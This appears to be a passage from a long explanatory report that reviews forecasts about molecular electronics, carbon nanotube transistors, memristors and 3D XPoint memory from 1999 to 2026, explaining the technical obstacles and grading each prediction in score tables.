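Testing the idea took more than twenty years because nobody could attach wires to a single molecule. According to Kwok and Ellenbogen's *Moletronics* (2002), it was still an open question in 1996 whether small single molecules could conduct electricity. Mark Reed's group at Yale then held a single benzene ring between two gold tips and, at 5 volts, passed 0.2 microamps through it, or about a trillion electrons a second.

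### The switches of 1999

In July 1999 Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) announced a switch made of rotaxane, a molecule in which a ring sits on a long axle with a stopper at each end. The researchers connected several switches into an AND gate. Each switch contained several million molecules and could not be closed again after it had opened.

A few months later, Reed and the chemist James Tour of Rice University reported a switch that could open and close repeatedly. They made a hole 30 nanometres wide, let about 1,000 molecules assemble in it, and put a metal contact on top. The current in the "on" state was more than 1,000 times that in the "off" state. A modified molecule held a bit for nearly ten minutes, whereas ordinary computer memory (DRAM) has to be refreshed every few milliseconds.

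Reed and Tour acknowledged what was missing. Their switch had two terminals and no equivalent of a transistor's gate. It could not amplify, and they wrote that a molecule able to both switch and amplify was "yet to be discovered". No one knew how to run a separate wire to each of billions of molecules either, because the wires would have to be finer than any factory could print.

HP addressed the wiring problem with the crossbar, a grid in which one set of parallel wires lies across another, with molecules between them at every crossing. Choosing one wire from each set selects one crossing, so 400 wires in each direction are enough for 160,000 bits. A crossbar can also tolerate faults. HP had built an experimental computer called Teramac that worked despite nearly a quarter of a million hardware defects, because its software found the bad parts and avoided them. But a crossbar of two-terminal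 switches cannot amplify signals, so silicon transistors at the edges must still restore them.

Heat was less of an obstacle than it had been for other alternatives to silicon. Reed and Tour calculated that a molecular device has to give off at least 50 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) at room temperature and the speeds of the time. A trillion such devices on a square centimetre, the density that DARPA hoped for, would produce 50 watts, which a fan can remove.

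### What people forecast, 1999 to 2003

The earliest dated forecast was probably Slashdot's misreading of an article about Reed and Tour's work. In November 1999 its post *Single Molecule Memory* linked to the article and added, "They say the technology is 3-5 years off." Readers objected in the comments that the article said only that papers at an engineering conference gave clues about where electronics would be in three to five years.

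Two months later a column in MIT Technology Review (2000) called the story of molecular computing "a Big Lie" and predicted that the "nano-bubble" would burst. The columnist accepted that single molecular switches worked but pointed out that nobody had connected billions of them, and mocked Reed's promise that molecular computers would be "dirt cheap". So far the column has been right about molecular computers. Its examples of earlier hype included computers that would translate languages and take dictation, and computers now do both.

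Reed and Tour had by then founded a company, Molecular Electronics Corporation, with three other scientists. Markoff (2000) reported that March in the New York Times article *Molecular Structure Used in Circuit System* that the company had no working prototype, but that its executives believed they had solved all the difficult research problems and would have working models in 18 to 24 months. Markoff added that most people thought commercial use was at least five or ten years away. The words "at least" make this general view a sceptical forecast, though it is easy to misread as a promise of products by 2010.

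A box printed with Reed and Tour's article that June said some researchers believed molecules could replace transistors "within the next decade". In the main text, Reed and Tour were more cautious, writing that the technology was too young for anyone to say whether it would ever overcome the wiring problem.

In November 2001 Thomas Theis, director of physical sciences at IBM's main research centre, told a chip design conference that chemically synthesised parts would begin to replace semiconductor logic and memory in ten years. He expected self-assembly to be pervasive within 20 to 50 years, according to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that summarised an EE Times report of the speech.

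Optimism peaked in the winter of 2001–02. The journal Science named molecular-scale circuits its Breakthrough of the Year for 2001. In February 2002 James Ellenbogen of the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US government, said the field "may be five to six years ahead of schedule" and that some of the research was nearly ready for industry. He gave no schedule, so the first claim cannot be checked. The Foresight Institute quoted him in a round-up that described coverage of the field as a "media drumbeat".

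The same month, Ellenbogen and Kwan Kwok of DARPA published a more specific plan, in which DARPA's programme would build and operate a 16-kilobit molecular memory by 2004. The largest they could report at the time had 16 bits, so the plan required a thousandfold increase in about two years.

The clearest commercial forecast came from HP's programme. According to IndustryWeek's *Technologies Of The Year*, its director, Stanley Williams, said in 2002 that the first products could be ready in five to ten years, and that one might replace the flash memory in digital cameras. His group had just made a 64-bit crossbar memory. The following year he predicted that molecular electronics would keep Moore's law going for another 50 years, and said, "I used to think it was impossible. Now I think it's inevitable."

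MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing the Transistor* (2003) reported that remark from a visit to his laboratory, which had little evidence that success was inevitable. Designing, making and testing one new molecule could take more than two years, and nobody had demonstrated a way to get gain. The programme was also small. Williams had 25 scientists and a four-year DARPA grant of $12.5 million, about half of which went to universities. Even if HP matched the grant, the total would be about a tenth of what IBM had spent on superconducting computers. HP's chief strategy officer, Shane Robison, called such projects "always a long shot".

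### The Schön affair

In October 2001, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, seemed to have made a molecular transistor with gain. He reported in Nature on a transistor made from a layer one molecule thick, and then in Science on transistors in which only a few molecules carried the current. Kwok and Ellenbogen cited both papers among the "important experiments" that had adopted the ideas of DARPA's programme.

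In the spring of 2002, other physicists noticed that graphs from different experiments by Schön contained identical noise. Noise is random, so two measurements should never produce the same pattern. In September, a committee chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford reported that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data. Bell Labs dismissed him, and the journals retracted the papers, including the two on molecular transistors.

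The fraud damaged the field's reputation more than its technical case. HP, UCLA, Yale and Rice had built their switches independently of Schön, and those switches still worked. But his results had supplied the missing amplifier, and without them molecular logic again lacked one, as it had after Reed and Tour's work in 2000. In December 2004 *Whence Molecular Electronics?*, whose authors included two of the scientists behind the rotaxane switch, conceded that some claims "may have been exaggerated" but called news stories of a crisis premature.

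### Switching without the molecule

An honest error did more harm to HP's programme. Kwok and Ellenbogen had admitted in 2002 that the mechanism of molecular switching "remains something of a mystery". Duncan Stewart of HP investigated it by replacing rotaxane with a plain chain of 18 carbon atoms, which has no ring to move and should have had no interesting electrical properties. "But it switched anyway," MIT Technology Review reported. *Metrology for Molecular Electronics* (Richter and Stewart, 2003) described controllable switching in a device made with eicosanoic acid, a simple fatty acid.

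In those control experiments, devices without a moving ring switched like similar devices that had one, so the switching wasn't evidence that the ring was responsible.

Later work suggested that the switching happened at the metal contacts rather than in the molecules. *Electronic Conduction and Switching in Metal / Molecule / Metal Structures*, a 2005 conference abstract from HP, reported that one or two channels less than 30 nanometres wide seemed to dominate the switching. If the whole layer of molecules had switched, current should have flowed through all of it. In 2008 *Electronic switching in nanoscale titanium oxide devices* reported that researchers had peeled finished devices apart and, in many cases, found titanium oxide a few nanometres thick where the titanium contact met the molecules. They had assumed that the contact formed a film of titanium carbide a few atoms thick there,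 and they concluded that the oxide did the switching. HP went on to develop the oxide as a memory device, the memristor.

However, some molecules probably do switch. *Molecularly inherent voltage-controlled conductance switching* reported voltage-dependent switching in one molecule across three set-ups, including a scanning tunnelling microscope and a pair of crossed wires. A metal oxide that forms in one set-up would be unlikely to explain the switching in all three.

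Jonathan Green, a doctoral student at Caltech, wrote that the motion of rotaxane's ring causes the switching when one electrode is silicon or carbon, but not when both are metal (*Ultra-dense crossbar molecular memory circuits*). HP's 64-bit memory had metal electrodes on both sides. So the chemists could be right about their molecules, but HP's best-known demonstration, the basis for Williams's forecast of products, was most likely an oxide memory.

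### The 160-kilobit memory of 2007

Green's circuit is the best test of what molecular memory could do. He built it with colleagues in James Heath's group at Caltech, and they published it in Nature in January 2007. Heath had earlier worked on the 1999 switch at UCLA. The circuit had 400 silicon wires crossing 400 titanium ones, each 16 nanometres wide, with a few hundred rotaxane molecules at each crossing. All 160,000 crossings fitted into an area the size of a white blood cell.

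To write a 1, the team applied about half the required voltage to one wire and the other half, with the opposite sign, to the wire that crossed it. Only the point where the two wires crossed received the full 1.5 volts or more, which moved the ring to the other end of its axle and let more current through. Every other crossing on the two wires received half as much and did not change. A pulse in the opposite direction wrote a 0, and applying 0.2 volts read the bit without changing it.

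Reading a bit was difficult because current in a crossbar can also flow through crossings other than the one being read. For example, a crossing might have a resistance of 1 unit when it stores a 1 and 1.5 units when it stores a 0. If one corner of a square of four crossings stores a 0 and the other three store 1s, current can pass directly through the 0 or go round through the three 1s, which add up to 3 units. Together the two routes have a resistance of 1 unit, so the 0 looks exactly like a 1. The team reduced the problem by grounding every wire it wasn't using, and counted a bit as good only if it carried at least about 1.5 times as much current when storing a 1 as when storing a 0.

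The wires were also too fine for the contacts. Each contact touched two to four wires at once, so the smallest unit the team could test was a group of about nine crossings. The team tested 128 of these groups, less than 1% of the circuit. About half showed some sort of switching, and a quarter passed the test. That left 30 usable bits, and the team used 24 of them to store the letters "CIT", for California Institute of Technology.

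*Molecular Electronic Crossbar Memory Circuits*, a thesis by another member of the team, adds that most good bits failed after about six cycles of writing and erasing, and that none lasted more than ten. Larger rotaxane switches had survived 100 to 1,000 cycles. Green suspected that molecules at the edge of a crossing were more easily damaged, and a smaller crossing has a larger share of its molecules at the edge. If so, shrinking the crossings, which was supposed to be the technology's advantage, made the damage worse.

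| | Molecular memory, 2007 | Commercial silicon memory, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per square centimetre | 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁹ (DRAM) |
| Bits shown to work | 30 | About a billion on one chip |
| Write cycles before failure | 10 at most | About 100,000 (flash) |
| Time a bit lasts unaided | About 75 minutes | Milliseconds (DRAM), years (flash) |
| Length of a write pulse | 0.2 seconds | Billionths of a second (DRAM) |

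Heat was a problem for the molecules. The team had to bake the electrical contacts at 450°C before adding the rotaxane, and put that delicate layer in as late as it could. An ordinary factory would have to rearrange its process to do the same. Heat could also erase stored bits by shaking the ring back to its resting place. With the energy barrier that Green gives, 22.5 kilocalories per mole, the standard formula for reaction rates predicts that a 1 lasts about 83 minutes at 25°C but only 7 seconds at 85°C, a temperature that computer chips often reach. DRAM holds its bits for a much shorter time, but it works because the computer keeps rewriting them. If each rewrite counts as a cycle, a molecular bit that survives ten cycles would wear out in little more than a minute at that temperature.

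The circuit also undermined the argument that molecular computers would be cheap. The molecules cost little, but the wires took a lot of work to make. According to the thesis *Molecular Electronic Crossbar Memory Circuits*, one worker could make about 20 arrays of silicon nanowires in a day. The thesis suggested stamping copies from a mould, which might have solved this, but HP's researchers had already spent months trying to stop wires from sticking to their own mould.

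Heath made only modest claims for the memory. "We're happy the damn thing worked," he said in Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled*, adding that the aim had been to develop a technique for manufacturing at molecular dimensions. In Chemistry World's *Rotaxanes race towards molecular RAM*, he said he didn't know whether such a circuit could ever go into a laptop, but that "we have time."

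The semiconductor industry's roadmap suggested that DRAM would need until about 2020 to reach a density similar to that of the 2007 circuit, and DRAM did take at least that long. Flash memory got there sooner by stacking its cells in layers. By early 2021 chipmakers had described flash chips with more than 170 layers that stored about a trillion bits per square centimetre. That was ten times the density of the 2007 circuit and equal to the theoretical limit Kwok and Ellenbogen had given for molecular devices.

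### Nanotube transistors

A carbon nanotube looks like a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder one or two nanometres across. The angle of the roll determines whether it conducts like a metal or a semiconductor. A semiconducting tube can replace the silicon channel in a transistor, so nanotube logic had the gain that molecular switches lacked. Teams at Delft University of Technology and IBM reported the first nanotube transistors in 1998, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*.

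In August 2001 IBM made a simple logic circuit, an inverter, from a single nanotube. Phaedon Avouris, who led the work, called nanotubes the top candidate to replace silicon once silicon features could not be made any smaller. In that statement he ranked nanotubes above the other candidates without predicting that any of them would succeed.

In October 2012, eleven years after its previous milestone, IBM announced a chip with more than 10,000 working nanotube transistors. Earlier experiments had managed a few hundred devices at most, while Intel's desktop processors of that year had 1.4 billion transistors. The IBM team had etched a pattern of hafnium-coated channels into a wafer and dipped it in a solution of nanotubes whose chemical coating bonded to the channels. In a release reproduced by InterNano, IBM said the devices were "poised to replace and outperform silicon technology". Physics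 Today (2012) called the result a significant step that was still far from an improvement on existing methods.

IBM set a date in 2014, but journalists reported it differently, which affects how the forecast is scored. Fierce Network, drawing on an MIT Technology Review article, wrote that IBM's engineers hoped to have the technology ready for commercial use "soon after 2020". eeNews Europe's headline, *IBM pledges nanotube transistor by 2020 or bust*, turned this into a deadline. Big Think went further and wrote that IBM expected to release nanotube transistors that would replace silicon as the standard in personal computers. By that time Avouris had moved on to other research.

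Wilfried Haensch, who ran IBM's nanotube project, explained the date by saying that chips would need features as small as 5 nanometres in about six years, and "that's where silicon scaling runs out of steam, and there really is nothing else".

### Sorting and placing the tubes

About a third of nanotubes are metallic when they form. A metallic tube can't be turned off, so even one in a transistor leaks current all the time. In 2012 IEEE Spectrum's *High Density Carbon Nanotubes Show Way Forward for Smaller and Faster Transistors* called purity the biggest remaining obstacle. The difficulty depends on the size of the chip. If each transistor contains five tubes and a fraction m of tubes are metallic, the chance that a transistor has at least one metallic tube is 1 − (1 − m)⁵.

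| Metallic tubes | Flawed transistors on a chip of 14,000 | Flawed transistors on a chip of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (unsorted) | About 12,000 | About 870 million |
| 1 in 100 | About 690 | About 49 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | Probably none | 50 |

Placing the tubes was the other difficulty. A stray tube between two gates can cause a short circuit, though IEEE Spectrum described layouts that work however the tubes lie. In 2015 IBM showed that it could shrink the metal contacts of a nanotube transistor below 10 nanometres without losing performance. ECS's *Developing Carbon Nanotube Transistors* reported that sorting and placement were still unsolved and that IBM hoped to have working technology by 2020.

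Laboratories have made progress on both since then. In 2019 a group led by Max Shulaker at MIT built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, which ran a program that printed "Hello, world!" The team used tubes of 99.99% purity, which would leave only a handful of flawed transistors on a chip of that size. It also chose combinations of logic gates that could tolerate the leakage. In 2020 researchers at Peking University reported wafers covered in well-aligned tubes, 100 to 200 per micrometre, with fewer than one metallic tube in a million.

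In the same year, Shulaker's group made nanotube transistors in commercial factories, which he called "a giant step forward" in a statement quoted by Future Timeline (2020). The advance was more in manufacturing than in scale. The 2019 processor has about half as many transistors as Intel's 8086 of 1978. Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford had put more than two million nanotube transistors on a chip in 2017, but most of those were used as gas sensors and did no computing.

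IBM's argument failed because chipmakers kept increasing the density of silicon chips by changing the transistor's shape, first into an upright fin and then into a stack of thin sheets with the gate wrapped around them. "5-nanometre" silicon chips went into phones in 2020, almost exactly when Haensch had expected silicon to reach its limit. By then "5-nanometre" was the label for a generation of chips, and the transistor gates were still more than 10 nanometres long. In May 2021, when its nanotubes should have been close to market, IBM announced a test chip with "2-nanometre" transistors made of silicon sheets.

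Nanotubes also seemed to offer too little improvement to justify their difficulty. IBM's simulations had predicted that they would perform at least five times as well as silicon. Five times is half the advantage Soffer had thought an optical computer would need, although a nanotube chip would let designers keep their familiar logic.

### The two fields in 2025 and 2026

No processor or computer memory based on molecular electronics or carbon nanotubes had reached the market by late 2026. Xue and Ratner's forecast period for practical molecular electronics had ended six years earlier.

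Research on molecular devices has moved from single molecules to thin films that imitate aspects of the brain. In 2021 Williams, who had left HP, helped to describe a device whose molecules gain electrons one by one as the voltage changes, switching it on and off several times. The University of Oklahoma reported that he modelled it with a series of "if-then-else" rules because ordinary physical equations would have been too complicated. In 2024 a team at the Indian Institute of Science, again with Williams, reported a film of related molecules in which each junction could hold any of more than 16,000 levels of conductance. Both are laboratory devices meant to work alongside silicon. A Canadian company, Nanolog Audio, has sold molecular junctions as parts for guitar distortion pedals, but this doesn't affect the scores because it isn't a computing use.

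Nanotube computing is further along but still far from competing with silicon. In 2024 the Peking University researchers described a small AI processor with 3,000 nanotube transistors, fewer than the MIT chip of five years earlier. Silicon "2-nanometre" chips, with tens of billions of transistors each, entered volume production in late 2025.

### Scores

Molecular Electronics Corporation's deadline was March 2002. Kwok and Ellenbogen's survey from the month before covers research by the company's founders in detail and mentions single switches and memory cells but no working circuit, so the forecast counts as false. DARPA's target is harder to judge, because the 2007 array had ten times as many crossings as the plan required, but DARPA had promised to operate the memory as well as build it.

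| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Hedge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, November 1999 | Single-molecule memory arrives | 2004 | None | False, and not what the linked article said |
| MIT Technology Review, January 2000 | Molecular computing won't deliver what its promoters say | None | None | True so far |
| Markoff, March 2000 | Commercial molecular circuits are at least five to ten years away | 2010 | "Generally believed" | True on time |
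| Molecular Electronics Corporation, in Markoff, March 2000 | The company has working models | March 2002 | "Believed" | False |
| Box in Reed and Tour's article, June 2000 | Molecules replace transistors | 2010 | "Could", "some researchers" | False |
| Avouris, August 2001 | Nanotubes are the top candidate to replace silicon | None | "Candidate" | Too vague to score |
| Theis, in the Foresight Institute's summary, November 2001 | Synthesised parts begin to replace semiconductor logic and memory | 2011 | None | False |
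| Theis, in the same summary | Self-assembly is in pervasive use | 2051 | "Should" | Still open |
| Ellenbogen, February 2002 | Nanoelectronics is five to six years ahead of schedule | None | "May" | Too vague to score |
| Kwok and Ellenbogen, February 2002 | A 16-kilobit molecular memory works | 2004 | A programme plan | False: the larger array of 2007 had 30 bits shown to work |
| Williams, in IndustryWeek, 2002 | First molecular products, perhaps replacing flash memory | 2012 | "Could" | False |
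| Williams, in MIT Technology Review, September 2003 | Molecular electronics extends Moore's law by 50 years | 2053 | "I think" | Still open |
| IBM, October 2012 | Nanotubes replace and outperform silicon | None | "Poised to" | Too vague to score |
| IBM, in Fierce Network, 2014 | Nanotube transistors are ready for commercial use | "Soon after 2020" | "Hope" | False: late 2026 is no longer soon after 2020 |
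| Big Think, 2014 | IBM's nanotube transistors become the standard in personal computers | "Soon after 2020" | "Expects" | False |

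## Memristors: the forecasts of the 2010s

A memristor is a two-terminal component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. It keeps that resistance when the current stops, so it can store a bit without power. HP announced one in 2008, after tracing the switching in its molecular devices to a layer of titanium oxide. By 2011 HP was forecasting that memristors would replace silicon memory, starting with flash, which keeps data in phones and solid-state drives when the power is off, followed by DRAM and then SRAM, the small, fast memory inside processors.

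### Chua's argument and HP's device

Leon Chua, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted the memristor in 1971 from a gap in circuit theory. The theory uses four quantities: voltage, current, charge (current added up over time) and flux (voltage added up over time). These form six pairs. Charge and current are linked by definition, and so are flux and voltage. A resistor links voltage and current, a capacitor links charge and voltage, and an inductor links flux and current. No known component linked the sixth pair, flux and charge, so Chua proposed the memristor.

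He defined its memristance as M = dΦ/dq, the change in flux per unit change in charge. Over a short time dt, dΦ is the voltage times dt and dq is the current times dt, so M equals voltage divided by current, which is a resistance in ohms. M can vary with q, the total charge that has flowed through the component, in which case the resistance depends on past current. If M is the same for every q, the component is an ordinary resistor.

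HP's device was a film of titanium dioxide a few nanometres thick between two metal electrodes. Pure titanium dioxide insulates, but each missing oxygen atom, or vacancy, leaves behind electrons that can carry current, so a region with many vacancies conducts. The vacancies are positively charged, so a voltage moves them through the film, extending the conducting region towards the far electrode or pulling it back, depending on the polarity. MIT Technology Review's *Machine Dreams* (2015) describes a researcher at HP's laboratory lowering a device's resistance a thousandfold with a mouse click. Later X-ray images showed oxygen atoms moving out of a conducting path into the area around it, according to R&D World's *Experiments Demonstrate How Memristors Work* (2016).

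In HP's 2008 model, the film is two resistors in series, one conducting and one insulating. Suppose the film's resistance is 100 ohms when all of it conducts and 100,000 ohms when none of it does.

| Share of the film that conducts | Resistance (ohms) |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| 50% | 50,050 |
| 90% | 10,090 |
| 99% | 1,099 |
| All | 100 |

The resistance falls about tenfold over the first 90% of the distance and another hundredfold over the last 10%. In a film 5 nanometres thick, that last 10% is half a nanometre, the width of two or three atoms, so small differences in where the atoms end up can change the resistance a great deal.

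Some physicists deny that HP's device is the memristor Chua proposed. They argue that a component whose state depended only on charge would drift with every random current, whereas a real memory needs an energy barrier to hold its state. The forecasts were about products, so the dispute doesn't affect their scores.

### Williams's forecasts, 2010 to 2012

On 31 August 2010 HP agreed to develop memristor memory with Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips. The product would be ReRAM, or resistive memory, which stores each bit as the high or low resistance of a thin film. Stanley Williams, who had led HP's molecular electronics programme, said end-user products were due by the end of 2013 (LaPedus 2010, *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor*).

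Engadget's *HP Labs teams up with Hynix to manufacture memristors* reported that Williams hoped memristors would match the price of flash in 2013, with at least twice the capacity and a tenth of the power. He stressed several times that this was a goal and not a commitment. "Over a sufficient amount of time", he expected memristors to replace flash, DRAM, hard disks and possibly SRAM. HP had also shown that memristors could perform logic, and Silicon UK's *HP, Hynix To Manufacture Memristors* raised the prospect of one chip replacing both the storage and the processor. Like the molecular switches, though, memristors have no gain, so they still need transistors.

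Flash then cost about $1.50 per gigabyte, DRAM more than a dozen times as much, and SRAM about $450, according to Scientific American's *Flash in the Can*. Williams argued that flash could not shrink much further. Jim Handy, a memory analyst, replied that nobody could know when flash would reach its limit, and the magazine concluded that until it did, new memories would struggle to match its cost. Like HP, Stuart Parkin of IBM was optimistic, and in the same article he expected a device using his magnetic "racetrack memory" within five years.

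Williams sounded more certain at a conference in Seville in October 2011. "Flash is a done deal," he said, according to PCR's *HP says memristor to replace flash in 18 months*. He said HP planned to have a rival to flash on the market within a year and a half and was "way ahead" of where it had expected to be. Spy Hunter's Slashdot post *HP To Introduce Flash Memory Replacement In 2013* quoted the rest of the timetable, which was a competitor for DRAM possibly in 2014 and "certainly by 2015", then a replacement for SRAM.

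HP softened this within days. Its spokeswoman Elisa Greene told Computerworld reporter Mearian that an article had misinterpreted Williams's comments. She said the company still aimed to have a product in 2013, but "we're not promising that right now".

In 2012 the date slipped. In a discussion Brown published in *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics*, Williams said HP would have something "technologically viable" by the end of 2013, but gave no launch date. MacSurfer's *HP Memristors Will Reinvent Computer Memory 'by 2014'*, relaying a report from The Register, put the launch at the end of 2014 at the earliest. An HP spokesman told the article's writer that the company had not committed to any product roadmap.

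Williams blamed economics for the uncertainty. Hynix made much of its money from flash, and memristors would take some of those sales, so the company had to time the launch carefully. He said the science was the easy part and that "literally any foundry could make memristors tomorrow". By his rule of thumb, development costs ten times as much as research and commercialisation ten times as much as development, which makes research about 1% of the total.

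Hynix may well have worried about its flash business, but the chips weren't ready either. In Scientific American's 2014 article *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon*, HP's chief architect, Kirk Bresniker, said the company was still searching the periodic table for the best combination of elements. MIT Technology Review reported that a year later Hynix was still sending wafers on which HP could only test memristors individually. HP's agreement with Hynix wasn't exclusive, so HP could have gone to another foundry if one had been able to make the chips.

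### The Machine

In June 2014 HP announced The Machine, a new kind of computer that would use memristors. Ordinary computers keep copying data between fast DRAM and slower storage, which HP said took up to 90% of a system's time and energy. The Machine would hold everything in one large pool of memristor memory, connected to its processors by light. AIwire's *HP Puts Memristors At The Heart Of A New Machine* (2014) reported that about three-quarters of HP's researchers were working on it. HP planned to have sample memristor chips in 2015, memory modules in 2016 and the first small devices in 2017. Meg Whitman, HP's chief executive, said the architecture would be available by the end of the decade.

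Martin Fink, the chief technology officer, compared eight racks of The Machine with Fujitsu's K supercomputer. K made 28.8 billion random memory updates a second and used 12.6 megawatts. The Machine would make 168 billion on 160 kilowatts, or about 460 times as many updates per joule. K was a working computer, but The Machine's figures depended on a memory chip that nobody could yet manufacture.

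By April 2015 the schedule was slipping again. Fink and Williams told MIT Technology Review that the first prototype memory chips could arrive in 2016, but a Hynix spokesman said of the prototypes, "There is no specific time line." Fink and Williams also said that people had misinterpreted the earlier statements about 2013. That defence is fair for 2010, when Williams called the date a goal, but harder to accept for 2011, when he was quoted directly as planning to have a chip on the market.

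In June HP switched The Machine to ordinary DRAM. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," Fink said, according to Engadget's *HP abandons futuristic tech for its futuristic supercomputer* (2015). HP said in a statement reproduced by 404 Tech Support (2015) that DRAM would stand in for memristors so that programmers could start work, and that getting from "lab to fab" was slow and difficult. HP still called the memristor the best candidate but stopped predicting when it would arrive.

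Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the part of HP that inherited the project, showed what looked like the final prototype in May 2017. It had 160 terabytes of memory shared among 40 processors (Feldman, 2017, *HPE Unveils New Prototype of Memory-Driven Computer*). The memory was conventional DRAM with batteries to preserve the data. The prototype tested the idea of a shared pool of memory but contained no memristors, and no version with memristors ever went on sale.

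### From one memristor to a memory chip

In 2015, Dmitri Strukov, lead author on HP's 2008 paper, pointed to the main technical gap. HP and Hynix had switched individual memristors trillions of times, but had not shown that large arrays worked as well. Edwin Kan, a memory researcher at Cornell, complained to MIT Technology Review that the technology had been "looking promising for too long". He thought companies were stuck trying to get from single devices to tightly packed chips that worked reliably.

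Resistance varies from one memristor to the next, and it also varies within each memristor from cycle to cycle because the atoms settle in slightly different places. Suppose a 0 has ten times the resistance of a 1, and resistance within each state typically varies by a factor of 1.26. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one cell in 3.5 million falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, which means about 37,000 wrong bits on a chip with 128 billion cells. If the typical variation rises to a factor of 1.41, about 55 million bits are wrong. A chip can correct some errors or rewrite bad bits, but this takes extra cells and time.

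Current also leaks through neighbouring cells, as it did in the molecular crossbar. To read one cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a circuit might apply the full voltage to that cell, which leaves half the voltage across the other 999 cells in the same column. If all the cells have the same resistance, those 999 together pass about 500 times as much current as the cell being read. Adding a selector to each cell, a second component that blocks current at low voltages, reduces this leakage. If the selector passes one ten-thousandth as much current at half voltage as at full voltage, the total leakage falls to about 10% of the signal.

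A transistor in each cell also stops the leakage, but it takes up space on the silicon surface. That makes it hard to stack the cells in layers, which was how HP hoped to beat flash on capacity.

Endurance was a problem mainly for the plan to replace DRAM. Williams told Scientific American in 2010 that a supercomputer might read or erase data in DRAM a billion billion (10¹⁸) times in three or four years. This looks too high for any one cell. At roughly 50 nanoseconds per access, a DRAM cell could be accessed about 2 × 10¹⁵ times in that period. Even this lower figure is about a thousand times the few trillion cycles that HP and Hynix had reported for individual memristors. Flash was easier to match because it lasted only hundreds of thousands of cycles.

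### 3D XPoint

In July 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a memory that had overcome many of these difficulties. It was a crossbar with 128 billion cells in two layers, and it was already in production. Intel (2015) described it as up to 1,000 times faster and more durable than flash and ten times denser than DRAM, and said it had "the potential to revolutionize" any device that needed fast access to large amounts of data.

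3D XPoint also stored bits as high or low resistance, but it used heat to switch an alloy between glassy and crystalline states. TechInsights (2017) examined a chip and found this phase-change alloy stacked with a selector made of a different alloy. Because the chip didn't use HP's oxide, it doesn't count as a success for HP's forecasts, but it was a test of whether a manufacturable, fast resistive memory could compete with flash.

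The speed of the cells mattered less in a finished product. Suppose a flash drive takes 80 microseconds to read its chips and another 10 in the controller and software. Making the chips 1,000 times as fast cuts the total from 90 microseconds to just over 10, so the drive becomes about nine times as fast. The products, which Intel sold as Optane, arrived two years late. According to Gwennap's *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, they were by then too expensive for most storage and too slow to replace a server's main memory.

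Handy (2017) had anticipated the losses. He told a flash memory conference in August of that year that 3D XPoint would lose money for at least its first two years, because the cost of making memory depends heavily on production volume. He thought only Intel could afford the losses, since it could lose $10 on the memory and earn $50 more on the processor sold with it.

Micron, Intel's partner, announced in March 2021 that it would stop producing 3D XPoint, citing "insufficient market validation" in a statement quoted by TechTarget's *Micron 3D XPoint supply will end with $900M fab sale to TI*. It had been losing $400 million a year on the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Fab to Texas Instruments for $900 Million*. Intel announced the end of Optane in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. Gwennap put the earlier losses at about $7 billion, nearly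 thirty times what IBM spent on superconducting computers.

### The falling price of flash

Flash had become much cheaper while its rivals were in development. In 2017 Feldman estimated that a billion gigabytes of flash would cost tens of cents per gigabyte, while the same amount of DRAM would cost dollars per gigabyte. Intel's 480-gigabyte Optane drive for desktop computers went on sale that year at about $600, or $1.25 per gigabyte, which was less than flash had cost in 2010.

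If flash cost 30 cents per gigabyte in 2017, its price had fallen by about a fifth each year since 2010. At that rate, a rival designed to match flash on price but launched four years late would have cost about 2.5 times as much as the flash then on sale.

Williams was partly right about the limits of flash. Manufacturers had trouble shrinking flat flash cells much further, so they stacked the cells vertically. A factory lays down dozens of films and then etches holes through the whole stack, so one expensive patterning step serves many layers. A crossbar like 3D XPoint needs another finely patterned set of wires for each layer of cells, so adding layers saves much less money. eeNews Europe's *Does phase change memory ride again with SanDisk* reported that 3D XPoint "struggled to go beyond a double-decker configuration" and suggested fabrication costs and poor yield as reasons for Intel's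 losses.

Optane never sold in enough volume to justify its special manufacturing process or to let Intel bring the cost down. IT Brew's *Intel finally shuts down its Optane business* (2022) observed that Optane drives couldn't compete on price with fast flash drives, and that flash "just keeps getting cheaper".

### What reached the market

ReRAM found a market inside other chips. In August 2013, within the time Williams had given for HP's product, Panasonic began mass-producing microcontrollers (small, simple processors) that contained a small amount of ReRAM. By 2025 Nordic Semiconductor was selling Bluetooth chips with 1.5 megabytes of it. In these chips, ReRAM mainly stores the program. A flash chip that holds a trillion bits has about 80,000 times the capacity of the ReRAM in Nordic's chips.

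The technical problems are easier to handle at this size. Each cell can have its own transistor to stop leakage, and endurance matters less because a device rarely rewrites its program. The competition is also weaker, since the kind of flash used in this market has nearly stopped shrinking. Flash needs high voltages and extra processing steps in the silicon, so it is hard to build beside the smallest transistors, but a factory can add ReRAM in the wiring layers above them.

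Weebit Nano, which licenses ReRAM designs to chipmakers, is at an earlier stage. Its partners include Texas Instruments, according to International Business Times' *Weebit Nano Shares Jump 6.6% as ASX Semiconductor Stock Extends Run* (2026). Design & Reuse's *Weebit Nano expands licensing agreements with key customers* reported that three customer designs using Weebit's memory had gone to the factory by August 2026. A second customer began testing finished chips in October, according to Design & Reuse's *Q1 FY27 Report*.

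Other companies want memristors to compute as well as store data. In a crossbar, the current through each cell is the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the currents in a column add up. With conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the column carries 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8 microamps. Like photonic AI processors, which do the same multiplication and addition with light, the crossbar is analogue, so variation between cells causes errors in the result.

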